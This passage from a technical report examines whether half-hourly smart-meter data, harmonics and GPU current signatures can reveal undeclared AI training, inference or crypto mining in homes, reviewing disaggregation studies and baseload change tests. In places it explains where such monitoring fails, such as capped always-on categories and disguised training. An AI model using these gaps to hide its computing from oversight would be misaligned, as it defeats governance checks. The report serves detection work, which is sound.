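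The largest deployment is in France. Petralia and Charpentier (2025), in *NILMFormer*, report that their transformer now supplies appliance breakdowns to millions of EDF's customers. They tested it on homes that it had not been trained on, using the matching ratio, which compares the estimated power ŷ with the true power y:

MR = Σ min(ŷ, y) / Σ max(ŷ, y)

A perfect estimate scores 1. The best scores were 0.69 for water heaters and 0.53 for central heating, both with 10-minute readings, and 0.62 for car charging with 30-minute readings. Washing machines, dishwashers and dryers, which EDF had grouped together, scored only 0.23.

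NILMFormer takes in 128 to 512 readings at a time, or about 3 to 11 days at half-hourly intervals. A window that long could easily include the start or end of a week-long calculation. Networks that use readings taken seconds apart have windows of minutes or hours, which would rarely include either.

But its treatment of those readings is awkward for constant loads. It first subtracts the window's mean μ from each reading x and divides by the standard deviation σ. If a 500 W computer runs throughout the window, every reading and the mean both rise by 500, and the standard deviation stays the same:

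((x + 500) − (μ + 500)) / σ = (x − μ) / σ

The normalized readings are therefore exactly what they would be without the computer. NILMFormer also passes the mean and standard deviation to the network separately, so the computer still appears as a higher mean, but that could have many other causes. Petralia and Charpentier had a similar problem with the fridge. In one-minute data with windows of 256 readings, NILMFormer scored 0.29 and an older convolutional network scored 0.49. They attribute this to the difficulty of isolating constant consumption.

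### Does the home have a desktop computer?

Unlike the studies in the previous section, Petralia, Charpentier and colleagues (2023), in *Appliance Detection Using Very Low-Frequency Smart Meter Time Series*, did include computers. They tried to detect whether an appliance was present at all, which is easier than working out when it was on. They compared 11 classifiers on 13 types of appliance, using five datasets:

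- REFIT and UK-DALE, cut into single days and labelled by whether the appliance ran that day
- an Irish trial with half-hourly readings from 4,225 homes between July 2009 and January 2011
- a year of half-hourly readings from EDF customers
- six months of 10-minute readings from other EDF customers

The Irish and French labels came from questionnaires about what each household owned.

The score was the macro F1, which averages the F1 for cases with the appliance and the F1 for cases without it. This prevents a classifier from scoring well by giving every home the same answer. Deciding by coin toss would score between 0.49 and 0.50 on each of the four datasets that included desktop computers. With all readings averaged to 30 minutes, the actual scores for desktops were:

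| Dataset | Average of all classifiers | Best classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Irish trial | 0.579 | 0.618 |
| EDF, one year | 0.528 | 0.571 |
| EDF, six months | 0.571 | 0.620 |
| REFIT, single days | 0.635 | 0.740 |

About half of the Irish homes had a desktop, so a score of 0.618 means the best classifier classified roughly 62 homes in 100 correctly. On the one-year EDF data, the best classifiers scored 0.841 for water heaters and 0.800 for electric heaters.

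Petralia and colleagues suggest that other appliances hide the computer's pattern in long records. The labels probably matter as much, because a household that reported owning a desktop in 2009 might have used it for an hour a day or hardly at all. A desktop drawing 80 W for four hours uses 0.32 kWh, while the 500 W computer running all day uses 12 kWh, nearly 40 times as much. REFIT's labels recorded whether the computer ran that day, and scores were higher there, although there were few test homes. These results are therefore good evidence that half-hourly readings reveal little about who owns an ordinary computer, but only weak evidence about whether they can reveal a sustained computing load.

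In the same study, the average detection score across the appliances tested fell by almost 0.1 when the interval between readings increased from 1 minute to 30 minutes. The score for InceptionTime, the best classifier overall on half-hourly data, fell by 0.15. The largest drop was for kettles, where the best classifier's score fell by 0.2. Desktop computers were also easier to detect with more frequent readings, even though they run for long periods. Petralia and colleagues recommend that suppliers record at least every 15 minutes. They also found that adding homes to the training data generally helped more than adding days from the same homes.

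Their next system, described in *ADF & TransApp* (Petralia, Charpentier and Palpanas, 2023), improved detection of several appliances but hardly improved it for desktops. The system cuts each home's record into shorter windows, about three weeks long in the best version. A transformer called TransApp estimates the probability that the appliance is present in each window, and the system combines them into one answer for the home. Before training TransApp on labels, researchers can pretrain it on unlabelled records by having it fill in hidden readings.

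On the Irish data, the version without this practice had the best desktop score, 0.626. The version with it scored 0.612 for desktops and 0.652 for laptops. Practice on nearly 200,000 unlabelled French records raised the scores for electric cars, electric heaters and water heaters to between 0.825 and 0.855, but the French tests did not include computers.

### When the householder supplies the answer

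Nanjundamurthy and colleagues, at Dublin City University, supplemented half-hourly data by asking each household what it owns. Their system divides a home's electricity among nine categories: car charging, water heating, cooking, washing, consumer electronics, lighting, fridge and freezer, always-on, and an unexplained remainder called "other".

It detects large loads by rules. For example, a sustained block of 2.3 to 3.8 kW counts as an immersion heater, and a load can count as cooking only if it falls around lunchtime or dinnertime. For small loads, it multiplies the questionnaire answers by typical consumption figures. It then adjusts the estimates for the nine categories so that they add up to the metered total.

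The researchers compared this hybrid with two other methods that they built, one using fixed rules for each appliance's power and duration and the other a factorial hidden Markov model. They used four sources of data:

- one Irish home, used to calibrate the system, with seven months of estimates from its supplier's app
- four UK-DALE homes, with 76 months of data in total
- 20 REFIT homes, with 366 months in total
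- 2,968 Irish smart meters, with about 4,880 years of readings but no record of what each appliance used

Their error measure is the average difference, in percentage points, between the estimated and reference shares of the nine categories. If a method puts 18% of a home's electricity in the wrong category, one category is 18 points too high and another is 18 points too low, so the error is 36 / 9 = 4 points.

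In the calibration home, the hybrid's error was 18.08 points without the questionnaire and 3.17 with it. The questionnaire alone, with no processing of the meter data, gave an error of 3.34 points. By the arithmetic above, the hybrid put about 81% of the electricity in the wrong category without the questionnaire and about 14% with it. The meter data improved the estimates for cooking and the fridge but raised the error for water heating from 5.01 to 10.70 points, because in this home the system calculates water heating as whatever is left over.

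This is one home, the researchers had tuned the system on it, and the reference figures were themselves a supplier's estimates. The British homes are a better test, because sub-meters supply at least some of the reference figures:

| Homes | Fixed rules | Hidden Markov model | Hybrid without questionnaire | Hybrid with questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK-DALE 1 | 12.32 | 15.36 | 8.70 | 7.42 |
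| UK-DALE 2 | 15.02 | 17.32 | 7.96 | 9.95 |
| UK-DALE 4 | 15.34 | 17.36 | 6.21 | 8.89 |
| UK-DALE 5 | 17.70 | 19.04 | 4.25 | 5.76 |
| REFIT, average of 20 | 13.30 | 19.23 | 7.46 | 7.72 |

REFIT has no questionnaire, so its last column uses only a list of the appliances in each home.

The hybrid had the lowest error in every home, but the questionnaire made its results worse in three of the four UK-DALE homes. Nanjundamurthy and colleagues blame this partly on the reference data. In those three homes, the sub-meters left more than half of the electricity unaccounted for, so a method scored worse for moving energy out of "other", even correctly.

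They also found that owning an appliance is a poor guide to how much a household uses it. The system estimated 30.2 kWh a month for a washing machine that used 3.4 kWh, and 9.9 kWh for another that used 27.4 kWh.

The overall errors also make the hybrid look better than it is. On the four categories with sub-meters (cooking, washing, electronics and fridge), the fixed rules beat the hybrid without its questionnaire in 13 of the 20 REFIT homes. Much of the hybrid's overall lead came from not assigning electricity to appliances the homes didn't have. In the first UK-DALE home, 61% of the hidden Markov model's error came from an electric car and an electric water heater that the home did not have. A model with a fixed list of appliances may therefore mislabel an unlisted load as an appliance on the list.

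### A load that nobody has declared

The Dublin system estimates the energy use of consumer electronics by multiplying the number of declared devices of each type by a constant for that type. A declared desktop gets the same estimate whether it runs for an hour a day or around the clock, and an undeclared desktop adds nothing to the electronics estimate.

The system estimates "always-on" use from the home's lowest overnight readings. A computer running day and night raises those readings by its full 500 W, so it fits the definition of always-on. But the system also caps the category, using limits from an earlier study of hourly data, *Non-intrusive load disaggregation solutions for very low-rate smart meter data* (2020). Nanjundamurthy and colleagues tried caps from 30 to 110 W and got the lowest errors at 40 to 50 W.

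Suppose a home's lowest overnight reading is 60 W without the computer and 560 W with it. Even under the 110 W cap, the always-on category can include only 50 W of the computer's 500 W. The other 450 W, or 10.8 kWh a day, should end up in whichever category the system calculates as the remainder. In most Irish homes that is "other". In homes that heat their water with a heat pump it is water heating, so the household would appear to use much more hot water than it does.

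The benchmarks cannot measure how serious this error is, because their reference figures also cap always-on use, at 15% of a month's electricity. The computer would use 360 kWh over 30 days, more than half the total in a home that otherwise uses 300 kWh.

The system could give several computers running together a more specific wrong label. A steady 3 kW load falls within the ranges for both an immersion heater and overnight car charging, which the system identifies as a block of 1.2 to 5 kW that varies little. A second stage removes doubtful car-charging detections and might remove this one. The system found substantial car charging in 283 of the 2,968 Irish homes, but the researchers had no record of which homes owned a car.

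A misclassified load may still stand out. The researchers compared each Irish home with similar ones, and among homes with above-median "other" use, the typical excess was 316 kWh a year. A 500 W computer running all year would use 4,380 kWh. A household comparing its use with its neighbours', or a utility looking for unexplained use, would probably notice that much. But the comparison excludes always-on use, so a system with a higher cap could correctly classify the computer as always-on and then never flag it.

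The French classifiers need answers only from the homes used for training, not from the home being examined. When Petralia and colleagues trained CamAL on ownership questionnaires from 558 French homes, it located car charging in other homes' half-hourly readings about as well as when they trained it on more detailed labels. Each questionnaire costs EDF about $10. The same approach might work for sustained computing, which is also a long, heavy load, if willing owners or utilities' inspections supplied the labels. However, hidden machines may not run the same way as declared ones.

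## What a computer looks like electrically

The computer in the examples so far draws a steady 500 W, but real ones draw anywhere from a few watts to about 15 kW. They differ from heaters and fridges in the shape of the current they draw and in how their power varies with their workload. Most of these differences last between a fraction of a millisecond and a few minutes, so ordinary smart-meter readings show very little of them.

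### Power at idle and under full load

In a computer that trains or runs AI models, most of the electricity goes to the graphics cards, also called graphics processing units (GPUs). Researchers usually read a card's power from its own sensor, which leaves out the rest of the machine. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, also measured at the wall. They plugged a desktop with an NVIDIA RTX 5080, a current gaming card, into a smart plug and took a reading every second. The idle desktop drew 48 W, of which the card used 22 W. Over an idle run and 12 ordinary workloads, including AI training, rendering and mining, the readings roughly fitted this line:

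wall power ≈ 0.97 × card power + 76 W

The 76 W is the power used by the rest of the computer while it is working. Individual readings typically differed from the line by 38 W, so the line gives only an approximate figure. At the card's rated maximum of 360 W, the whole computer would draw about 425 W.

| Machine | Idle | Full load | Energy per day at full load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 5–15 W | 65–140 W | 1.6–3.4 kWh |
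| Gaming PC with one RTX 5080 | 48 W | about 425 W | 10 kWh |
| AI workstation with one L40S card | about 70 W | about 415 W | 10 kWh |
| Machine with four L40S cards | about 200 W | 1.4 kW or more | 34 kWh or more |
| Bitcoin mining machine | normally either running or off | 3–3.5 kW | 72–84 kWh |
| Server with eight B300 chips | not given | 14.5 kW | 348 kWh |

The laptop and mining-machine rows are rough typical ratings, not measurements. For laptops, the upper figures are what common chargers can supply.

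The workstation row is based on a measurement in *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller* (2026), where an L40S drew 349 W in a training-like test and about 44 W at idle. The rest of the computer is assumed to use as much as Rahman and Tajdari's desktop. The four-card row is based on the same assumption and on the 350 W limit per card that *LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) lists for the L40S. A real four-card machine would probably need a larger processor and more cooling, so it is likely to use more power than the row shows.

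NVIDIA's guide to its DGX B300 server gives a power consumption of 14.5 kW and a maximum of 15 kW, but no figure for idle power. Its eight AI chips, rated at 1,100 W each, account for 8.8 kW, and the processors, fans, networking and power losses account for the rest. At 230 volts, 14.5 kW is about 63 amperes, which is most or all of what a typical European home's connection can supply. Anyone hiding AI computing in ordinary homes would more plausibly use the smaller machines.

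The power a chip draws at "full load" also depends on the program. Zand, Nguyen and Runesha (2026) found in *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* that B300 chips drew only 36 to 53% of their rated power on some image-processing work but 95 to 97% on another image model. The L40S drew 237 W in a test limited by memory speed and 349 W in the training-like test, although its reported utilization was 100% in both. An estimate that multiplies the number of cards by their rated power can therefore be too high by half or more.

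### How the power supply draws current

Computer parts run on a low, constant voltage, commonly 12 volts, while the mains supplies a high voltage that reverses direction many times a second. A switched-mode power supply converts one to the other:

1. Diodes, which pass current in only one direction, turn the alternating voltage into one that never reverses.
2. A capacitor stores charge at close to the peak of the mains voltage, about 325 volts on a 230-volt supply.
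3. Transistors switch this stored voltage on and off tens of thousands of times a second or more, and a small transformer steps it down.

In the simplest design, current flows through the diodes only when the mains voltage is higher than the capacitor's. The supply therefore draws no current for most of each cycle, then recharges the capacitor in a short pulse near each voltage peak.

Harmonics arise because any repeating wave is a sum of smooth waves at the mains frequency and its multiples. A heater's current is a single smooth wave, but a train of short pulses needs many. The positive and negative pulses mirror each other, which leaves only the odd multiples. Suppose the supply draws a flat pulse lasting 3 milliseconds in every 10-millisecond half-cycle. Each pulse covers 54 degrees of the full cycle. The size of the nth harmonic, relative to the component at the mains frequency, is then:

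|sin(27° × n)| / (n × sin 27°), for n = 3, 5, 7 …

This gives a third harmonic, at 150 cycles a second, of 73%, a fifth of 31% and a seventh of 5%. The power factor is about 0.75. A 500 W computer with this supply would draw about 2.9 amperes, while a 500 W heater draws 2.2. Real pulses are rounder, but the pattern is similar.

Power-factor correction reduces the harmonics. The cheapest form is a coil that spreads out each pulse of current. Active correction adds a second switching circuit between the diodes and the capacitor, which adjusts the current thousands of times a second to follow the mains voltage. A good active circuit brings the power factor close to 1 and removes most of the harmonics. The computer then draws current much as a heater does, so harmonics and reactive power are much less useful for distinguishing the two.

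The usefulness of harmonics therefore depends on how many computers have power-factor correction. Gül (2021), in *The Detection of Illicit Cryptocurrency Mining Farms in Electrical Distribution Systems*, argues that correction is uncommon in computer power supplies because of its cost. The paper reports strong harmonics from three brands of computer made in 2010, 2013 and 2018, but this sample is small and ageing. The 80 Plus efficiency label, which most desktop power supplies on sale now carry, requires a power factor of at least 0.9. The international standard on harmonics from individual devices is also looser for equipment using 75 W or less, which includes many laptop chargers. The computers that draw the most power are therefore probably the most likely to have correction.

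### Harmonics on the neutral wire

Gül proposed that electricity companies could find mining farms by their harmonics. To support the idea, Gül measured two groups of computers, one with 10 desktop towers and a server and the other with 40 towers and a server. Both were on a three-phase supply, in which three live wires share a neutral wire that carries the return current. In both groups, the dominant current on the neutral was at the third harmonic and its multiples. It exceeded the current at the mains frequency by more in the larger group than in the smaller one.

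Uncorrected power supplies should produce this effect. The voltages on the three live wires are a third of a cycle, or 120 degrees, apart, so three equal currents at the mains frequency add up to zero on the neutral. The third harmonic completes three cycles for every mains cycle, so its currents on the three wires are 3 × 120 = 360 degrees apart, which puts them in step, and they add together on the neutral. With equal loads on each wire, the neutral would carry no current if the loads were heaters, but about 1.7 times as much as each live wire if they drew the 3-millisecond pulses described above.

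But Gül measured only desktop towers, so the measurements do not show that the method detects miners. A mining machine with a corrected power supply would put much less third-harmonic current on the neutral. Gül also did not measure buildings full of other electronics for comparison, so there is no false-alarm rate. Gül accepts that third harmonics on a neutral don't always come from computers, but expects them to be a useful sign because mining equipment uses far more power than anything else in a mining farm. That would not be true of one gaming PC in an occupied house.

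The effect also requires a three-phase supply. Most British and Irish homes have one live wire and one neutral, which carry the same current, so measuring the neutral gives no extra information. American homes typically have two live wires with voltages half a cycle apart. The currents from equal loads on the two wires cancel on the neutral at the third harmonic as well as at the mains frequency, and a mining machine connected across both live wires puts no current on the neutral.

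Gül found high harmonic currents on the live wires but no distinctive pattern, and a comparison of the harmonics of various devices showed nothing that set computers apart. This negative result is the more relevant one for most homes. *The detection of illicit cryptocurrency mining farms with innovative approaches* (Dindar and Gül, 2022), a later journal article, again relies on field tests of the neutral line at "data centers". Its conclusion that electricity companies can detect illegal mining this way goes well beyond that evidence. A high third harmonic on a three-phase neutral could reasonably prompt a utility to look more closely at a large commercial customer, but it is poor evidence about a household.

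The 2021 paper also suggests measuring the electrical noise that a power supply's switching puts on the wiring. In earlier measurements it cites, a desktop tower raised the noise by up to 55 decibels above the background, mostly at frequencies below 4 MHz, while a laptop charger raised it by up to 15 decibels. The main drawback, according to *A Step towards Advanced Metering for the Smart Grid* (Ul Haq and Jacobsen, 2016), is that the noise depends strongly on the building's wiring.

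### Training, inference, gaming and mining

A computer's power draw also varies over seconds and minutes, depending on what it is doing. The best measurements come from data-centre cards, and most exclude the rest of the computer.

Each cycle of training an AI model involves running a batch of examples through the model, working out how to change its internal numbers, and applying the change. Wang and colleagues recorded the power of each card ten times a second during 1,788 runs of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). After two flat stretches while the program started, power rose and fell regularly with each cycle. When the program saved a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, calculation largely stopped and power dropped close to the level of an idle card.

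In large training runs, many chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, which makes their power use swing. In *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, Ko and Zhu (2025) modeled these swings to study their effect on the grid. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) use a version of this model in which power falls by about 30% roughly once a second. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) supports the general pattern with measurements from eight servers training a large language model. Their power followed a square wave, dropping on all eight at regular intervals.

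A home machine with one card doesn't pause to wait for other cards. Kimpson and colleagues found that on a single A100 running at full load, the training cycle changed a draw of about 370 W by only about 0.4%, or 1.5 W, which a fridge light would hide in a house's total. The pattern also depends on the hardware. In *Energy Consumption in Parallel Neural Network Training* (2025), the power draw of A100 cards training a weather model swung widely and kept falling back to a baseline, while that of newer H100 cards training the same model stayed within a narrower range and did not fall back. A training run spread over many homes would have to exchange results over slow internet connections, which might make the pauses longer and easier to see, but none of these studies measured such a run.

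Inference means using a finished model, such as to answer questions. Its power draw depends mainly on when requests arrive. For each request, the card draws high power briefly while it processes the prompt, then lower power for longer while it generates the answer. When requests came in bursts, the cards in Wang and colleagues' tests fell to idle between them, and the range over which power varied widened from about 20 W to 1,100 W. With a constant supply of requests, power never fell to idle. Heavy enough demand held the cards at their power limit, and any further work took longer without using more power. So a home machine working through a long queue of documents could draw power almost as steadily as a heater, while one answering its owner's occasional questions would draw it in bursts.

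Gaming has no fixed cycle. The graphics card's load changes with the scene and usually drops in menus and loading screens. Most sessions end after a few hours, which is probably the easiest difference to see on a meter.

Mining should be the steadiest of the four, because the machine repeats one kind of calculation and does not wait for a user or for other machines. The stand-in for a mining program in *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller* drew 87.2 W on the L40S and varied by 0.5%. This was a quarter of the power in the training-like test, and the card's reported utilization was 0% throughout. Someone mining for money would normally work the card much harder, so the test shows that a program can draw nearly constant power, but not how much power real mining on that card would use.

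Mining, training on a single card, and inference with a full queue could all draw nearly steady power at the wall, with a drop at each checkpoint during training.

Faster measurements inside the computer separate workloads much better. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the cables supplying one H200 card and took 10 million samples a second for five seconds at a time. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not been trained on. The most recognizable part of training was a brief dip in power when the program updates the model.

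*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) repeated the analysis on the same recordings, with fewer features and a lower sampling rate, and reached 91%. It also tested a version of the classifier that Gargiulo and Kulp had designed to resist disguised training. On new recordings, this version labelled every sample of prompt processing as training. The method may need recalibrating for each new set of equipment, as disaggregation often does for each new home.

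The probe also had an advantage over any electricity meter because it was between the power supply and the card. The power supply's capacitor smooths out fast changes before they reach the mains, and every other appliance in the home then adds its own current. The 97% is therefore not an estimate of what anyone could achieve at the meter.

### Which of these signatures a smart meter reports

To record a wave, an instrument must sample at least twice as fast as the highest frequency of interest. Ul Haq and Jacobsen give higher practical minimums for electricity monitors. Measuring the effective current and voltage, from which a meter can work out power factor, takes 16 samples per mains cycle, or 800 a second at 50 Hz. Measuring total harmonic distortion takes 64 per cycle (3,200 a second), and measuring individual harmonics takes 256 (12,800 a second).

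Gargiulo and Kulp found that most of the signal from AI work lay below about 20,000 cycles a second. Their classifier did almost as well when they kept only one sample in 256, or about 39,000 samples a second. Kimpson and colleagues found in simulations that detecting the one-second cycle of large training runs required at least two meter readings a second, each averaged over half a second or less. With one reading a second, the share of training runs detected fell from nearly 100% to 33%. Their method detects any regular cycle, including those in some inference work.

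| Signature | Rate needed | In ordinary smart-meter data? |
|---|---|---|
| Noise from power-supply switching | Millions of samples a second | No |
| AI workload patterns in a card's supply current | About 39,000 samples a second, inside the computer | No |
| Individual harmonics | 12,800 samples a second | Rarely |
| Total harmonic distortion | 3,200 samples a second | Rarely |
| Power factor | 800 samples a second | Sometimes |
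| One-second training cycle | 2 readings a second | No |
| Checkpoint drops and gaps between requests | A reading every few seconds | No, but a device in the home may supply it |
| Sustained high power | A reading every 15 to 60 minutes | Yes |

A meter has to sample many times per cycle to calculate power, so its electronics may be fast enough for some of the harmonic measurements. But the 2019 American review found that many utilities had not enabled those measurements.

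Access to the full waveform would help identify appliances, but not in every case. *Learning from Power* (Jorde, 2021) describes a neural network trained to identify appliances from rapidly sampled electrical signals. It scored a perfect F1 of 1 on one public dataset and 0.69 on another. A computer with a corrected power supply would be among the harder appliances to recognize this way, because its current is close to a smooth wave.

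Some British meters provide 10-second readings, which fall between these extremes. Suppose a home computer pauses for 20 seconds every half-hour to save a checkpoint, and its power drops by 300 W each time. Two or three consecutive 10-second readings would show the drop, and its regular recurrence would suggest that the load was a computer. In half-hourly data, each pause lowers the average by only 3.3 W, and because every interval contains a pause, the pauses don't make one reading differ from the next.

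## Telling constant computing from other constant loads

A computer under sustained load raises every half-hourly reading. The rise is easiest to see at night, when the household is asleep and few other things switch on and off, but dehumidifiers, fish tanks and medical devices also run then. An analyst has to work out how much the home's night-time use normally varies, and then what else could have raised it.

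### Estimating baseload from the lowest readings

A whole day's readings are too erratic to compare directly. *How to Effectively Manage the Energy in Residential Systems* (2026) uses a year of data from an ordinary single-family house, which consumed 3,425 kWh, an average of 391 W. The house's 10-second readings had a standard deviation of 446 W, nearly as much as the spare-room computer draws, and reached 9,229 W. Half-hourly averaging would reduce that spread, but cooking and washing would still cause large swings.

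Analysts estimate baseload from the lowest readings. If the half-hourly readings on one night are 0.09, 0.07, 0.11 and 0.08 kWh, the minimum is 0.07 kWh, an average of 140 W over that half hour. *A Hybrid ICT-Solution for Smart Meter Data Analytics* (2016) uses a less extreme figure, the lowest point on a line marking the bottom 10% of the home's readings.

*Home Idle Load* (Delforge, Schmidt and Schmidt, 2015), written for the environmental group NRDC, is the main American study of idle load in homes. It takes the lowest hourly reading that recurred during each month, then averages the 12 monthly figures. It uses months rather than days because someone may be up all night once, but hardly ever for a month. A month is too long for detecting computing, however, because a calculation that lasts ten days leaves 20 ordinary nights in the month, so the monthly minimum would not change.

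A nightly minimum changes at once, but if the computer stops for one full half-hour each night, the minimum falls to its level before the computing began. The average over the night would still show most of the rise, but it also includes car charging and storage heating. *Using smart meters to identify energy use profiles* (Pinto and Gorman, 2025) takes average consumption from midnight to 4 am partly to pick up those two loads.

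All of these estimates include some devices that are not always on. A fridge that runs for part of every hour, for example, adds to every hourly reading. Delforge and colleagues compared reading intervals in the same homes and found that baseload was 18% lower with 15-minute readings than with hourly ones. They concluded that roughly a quarter of their hourly baseload came from appliances that cycle on and off. These appliances don't matter much for detecting a change, provided they run the same way before and after it.

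### How much baseload varies between homes

Delforge and colleagues found an average baseload of 218 W across 70,000 northern Californian homes in 2010 and 2011. In a separate sample of 2,750 homes around San Francisco, the median baseload was 185 W, with a quarter of homes below 119 W and a quarter above 282 W. Baseload was 1,000 W or more in 1.3% of homes.

English homes were similar. CAR, a consultancy that analyzed a government survey of 250 homes from 2010 and 2011, put average overnight power at about 220 W. Sense (2018), which sells home energy monitors, reported 350 W for more than 4,000 American homes. Those homes also used more than twice as much electricity overall as the Californian ones, so Sense's customers were probably not typical. All these figures are old, and household electronics have changed a good deal since.

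Knowing a home's size, age and number of occupants doesn't narrow the range of likely baseloads much. Baseload had a correlation of 0.59 with home size, 0.22 with number of occupants and −0.10 with home age. Among homes of similar size, those in the top quarter still had two to three times the baseload of those in the bottom quarter. *An Empirical Benchmark of Deep Time-Series Models for Smart Meter Energy Forecasting* (2026), which uses readings from 5,561 London homes, notes that night-time use differs relatively little between categories of household.

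A high baseload is therefore weak evidence of any particular kind of load. Running the spare-room computer would raise the baseload of a home at the Californian median from 185 to 685 W. Delforge and colleagues also audited ten homes device by device, and three had baseloads of 488, 560 and 1,255 W. The last was a 1,500-square-foot house with two occupants and 120 electrical devices, and the devices the auditor could measure accounted for only 34% of its baseload. An analyst with only the smart-meter readings would have little chance of accounting for most of a baseload like that.

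### Comparing a home with its own past

A better test is whether the home's baseload has changed. Delforge and colleagues suggested that utilities look for large changes so they could warn customers about things like a fan left running.

Take the mean nightly minimum for n nights before a date, B₁, and for n nights after it, B₂. Let s be the standard deviation of the minimum from night to night. Then:

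- rise = B₂ − B₁
- standard error = s × √(2/n)

The standard error is the typical size of the difference that chance alone would produce. If s is 40 W and there are 14 nights on each side, the standard error is 40 × √(2/14), or about 15 W. A rise of 45 W is three standard errors. If the nightly readings are independent and follow a normal distribution, chance would produce a rise that large about once in 740 comparisons.

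The spare-room computer's 500 W is 11 times that threshold. It would stand out after a single night, because comparing one night with the previous 14 gives a standard error of about 41 W and a threshold of 124 W. A laptop drawing 65 W while charging and in use would only just exceed the 14-night threshold.

The 40 W is an example, and an analyst should calculate s separately for each home. Jin (2021), in *Investigating Underlying Drivers of Variability in Residential Energy Usage Patterns*, found that homes with elderly residents had the steadiest daily patterns, while children and electric dryers were the best predictors of variable patterns. The study covered the whole day, but these differences probably hold at night too.

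### Why the threshold has to be higher

Consecutive nights are correlated, because cold nights tend to follow cold nights and a family that is away on Tuesday is probably away on Wednesday. Fourteen correlated nights contain less information than fourteen independent ones, so the true standard error is larger than the formula gives.

Let ρ be the correlation between one night and the next, and suppose that it shrinks by the same factor with each further night. The standard error must then be multiplied by:

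√( 1 + 2 Σₖ (1 − k/n) ρᵏ ), with k running from 1 to n − 1

For s = 40 W and 14 nights on each side, ignoring any correlation between the two fortnights, this gives:

| Correlation between successive nights | Standard error | Three standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 W | 45 W |
| 0.5 | 25 W | 75 W |
| 0.8 | 38 W | 114 W |

Nanjundamurthy and colleagues had the same problem when they compared disaggregation methods month by month within one home. They warned that seasonal correlation made their significance tests too favourable, and gave more weight to the number of months in which each method performed best.

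Seasonal change causes a different error, which grows with more data. Suppose a home's nightly minimum rises by 2 W a night during autumn. The midpoints of two adjacent fortnights are 14 days apart, so the test shows a rise of 28 W even with no new load. With 60 nights on each side, the false rise is 120 W, while the calculated standard error falls to 7 W.

Household loads can also rise or fall with the season. CAR found that fridges and freezers used about half their annual average in January, while electric heating ran mostly in the cold months and heavily between 10 pm and 1 am. In July, homes used more electricity at night than the annual average.

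Analysts can correct for some of this:

- Protopapadakis, Garbi and colleagues (2020), in *Creating a Baseline for Robust Energy Savings Estimation in Households*, build an hourly baseline for each household and adjust for conditions such as temperature before comparing "now" with "then".
- *EnThM* (2026), a method for detecting electricity theft, sets separate thresholds for each season and time of day.
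- An analyst can also subtract the average change in similar homes nearby, which had the same weather.

Holidays need separate treatment because a family's return can look like a new constant load. Suppose a family's baseload is 180 W when they are at home and 100 W when they are away with the television and computers unplugged. If they were away for seven of the 14 earlier nights, the mean after they return will be 40 W higher than the mean for those 14 nights, almost enough to pass the simplest threshold. *Occupancy Detection Based on Electricity Consumption* (2023) describes a way to find absences of several days in French half-hourly data, so an analyst could leave those nights out of the earlier mean. Those nights are also good for finding a computer that kept running, since little else is on apart from the fridge and perhaps the water heater.

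The test also assumes that the analyst knows which date to examine. Testing every date in a year or every home in a city makes it much more likely that some results will pass by chance, so a threshold of three standard errors is too low for a wide search.

### Loads that resemble a computer

A genuine rise in baseload shows only that there is a new constant load. The analyst then checks how the rise is spread over the day by comparing the two fortnights separately for each of the 48 half-hours. A computer running without a break adds 500 W to all 48, while a load on a timer adds to only some of them. Daytime readings vary more, but the test can still work. If readings at 6 pm have a standard deviation of 300 W and the days are independent, the standard error of the difference between the fortnights is about 113 W, less than a quarter of the 500 W rise.

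The table lists the main alternatives. The powers are rough typical ratings, and individual models may fall outside them.

| Load | Typical power | Usual pattern | What separates it from a computer | Do half-hourly data show it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fridge or freezer | 80–200 W while running | Cycles day and night | Cycling | Partly, and the average is small |
| Dehumidifier | 200–700 W | Cycles with humidity | Cycling, damp weather, motor's power factor | Not if it runs non-stop |
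| Aquarium heater | 50–300 W | Cycles day and night | Cycling, less use in warm rooms | Rarely |
| Portable space heater | 0.5–3 kW | Cycles if it has a thermostat | Use falls in mild weather | Usually, over several weeks |
| Pool pump | 0.1–2 kW | 6–12 hours a day on a timer | Same start and stop times daily | Yes, unless it runs slowly all day |
| Well pump | 0.5–2 kW | A few minutes at a time | Runs when someone uses water | Yes, as the minimum hardly changes |
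| Heat pump | 0.5–4 kW | Longer or harder on cold days | Link to outdoor temperature | Yes, over several weeks |
| Grow lights | 0.1–1 kW or more | 12–18 hours a day | A dark period at the same time daily | Yes, unless they are never off |
| Oxygen concentrator | 300–600 W | Up to 24 hours a day | Motor's power factor | No |
| Overnight car charging | 1.2–7 kW | 2–12 hours, not always nightly | Start time and block length | Usually |
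| Home server | 20–300 W | All day, every day | Lower power, if anything | No |

The main way to tell constant computing from other constant loads is to look for the switching patterns of timers and thermostats. Car charging, for example, often starts when a cheap tariff begins and stops when the battery is full. Charging and computing can be equally steady while they run, so start and end times are more useful than steadiness.

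A midnight peak can have several causes. *CROCS* (2026), which groups Australian solar homes by their daily patterns of electricity use, found one pattern concentrated around midnight and suggests shift workers, electric water heaters and pool pumps as explanations.

Constant loads are difficult to tell from computing when they have no timer, no thermostat and no link to the weather. An oxygen concentrator for someone with lung disease can draw 350 W around the clock, and it may start on the day the patient comes home from hospital. In half-hourly data it would look like a gaming PC that had just started a long calculation. A dehumidifier would look the same in a cellar too damp for it ever to switch off. One of the ten audited Californian homes had a basement fan that had been installed after a flood and forgotten for more than six months. In another, a 90 W halogen light in the dining room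 had been on for several years.

Power factor would help distinguish a computer from motors, such as those in concentrators and older fans, but it would not help much with heaters or lamps if the computer's power supply has power-factor correction. Home servers are even harder to distinguish because they are computers too. Most use far less power than a machine running AI models, but an old office server may use about as much as a desktop with a modest graphics card.

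### A steady 500 W in a small flat

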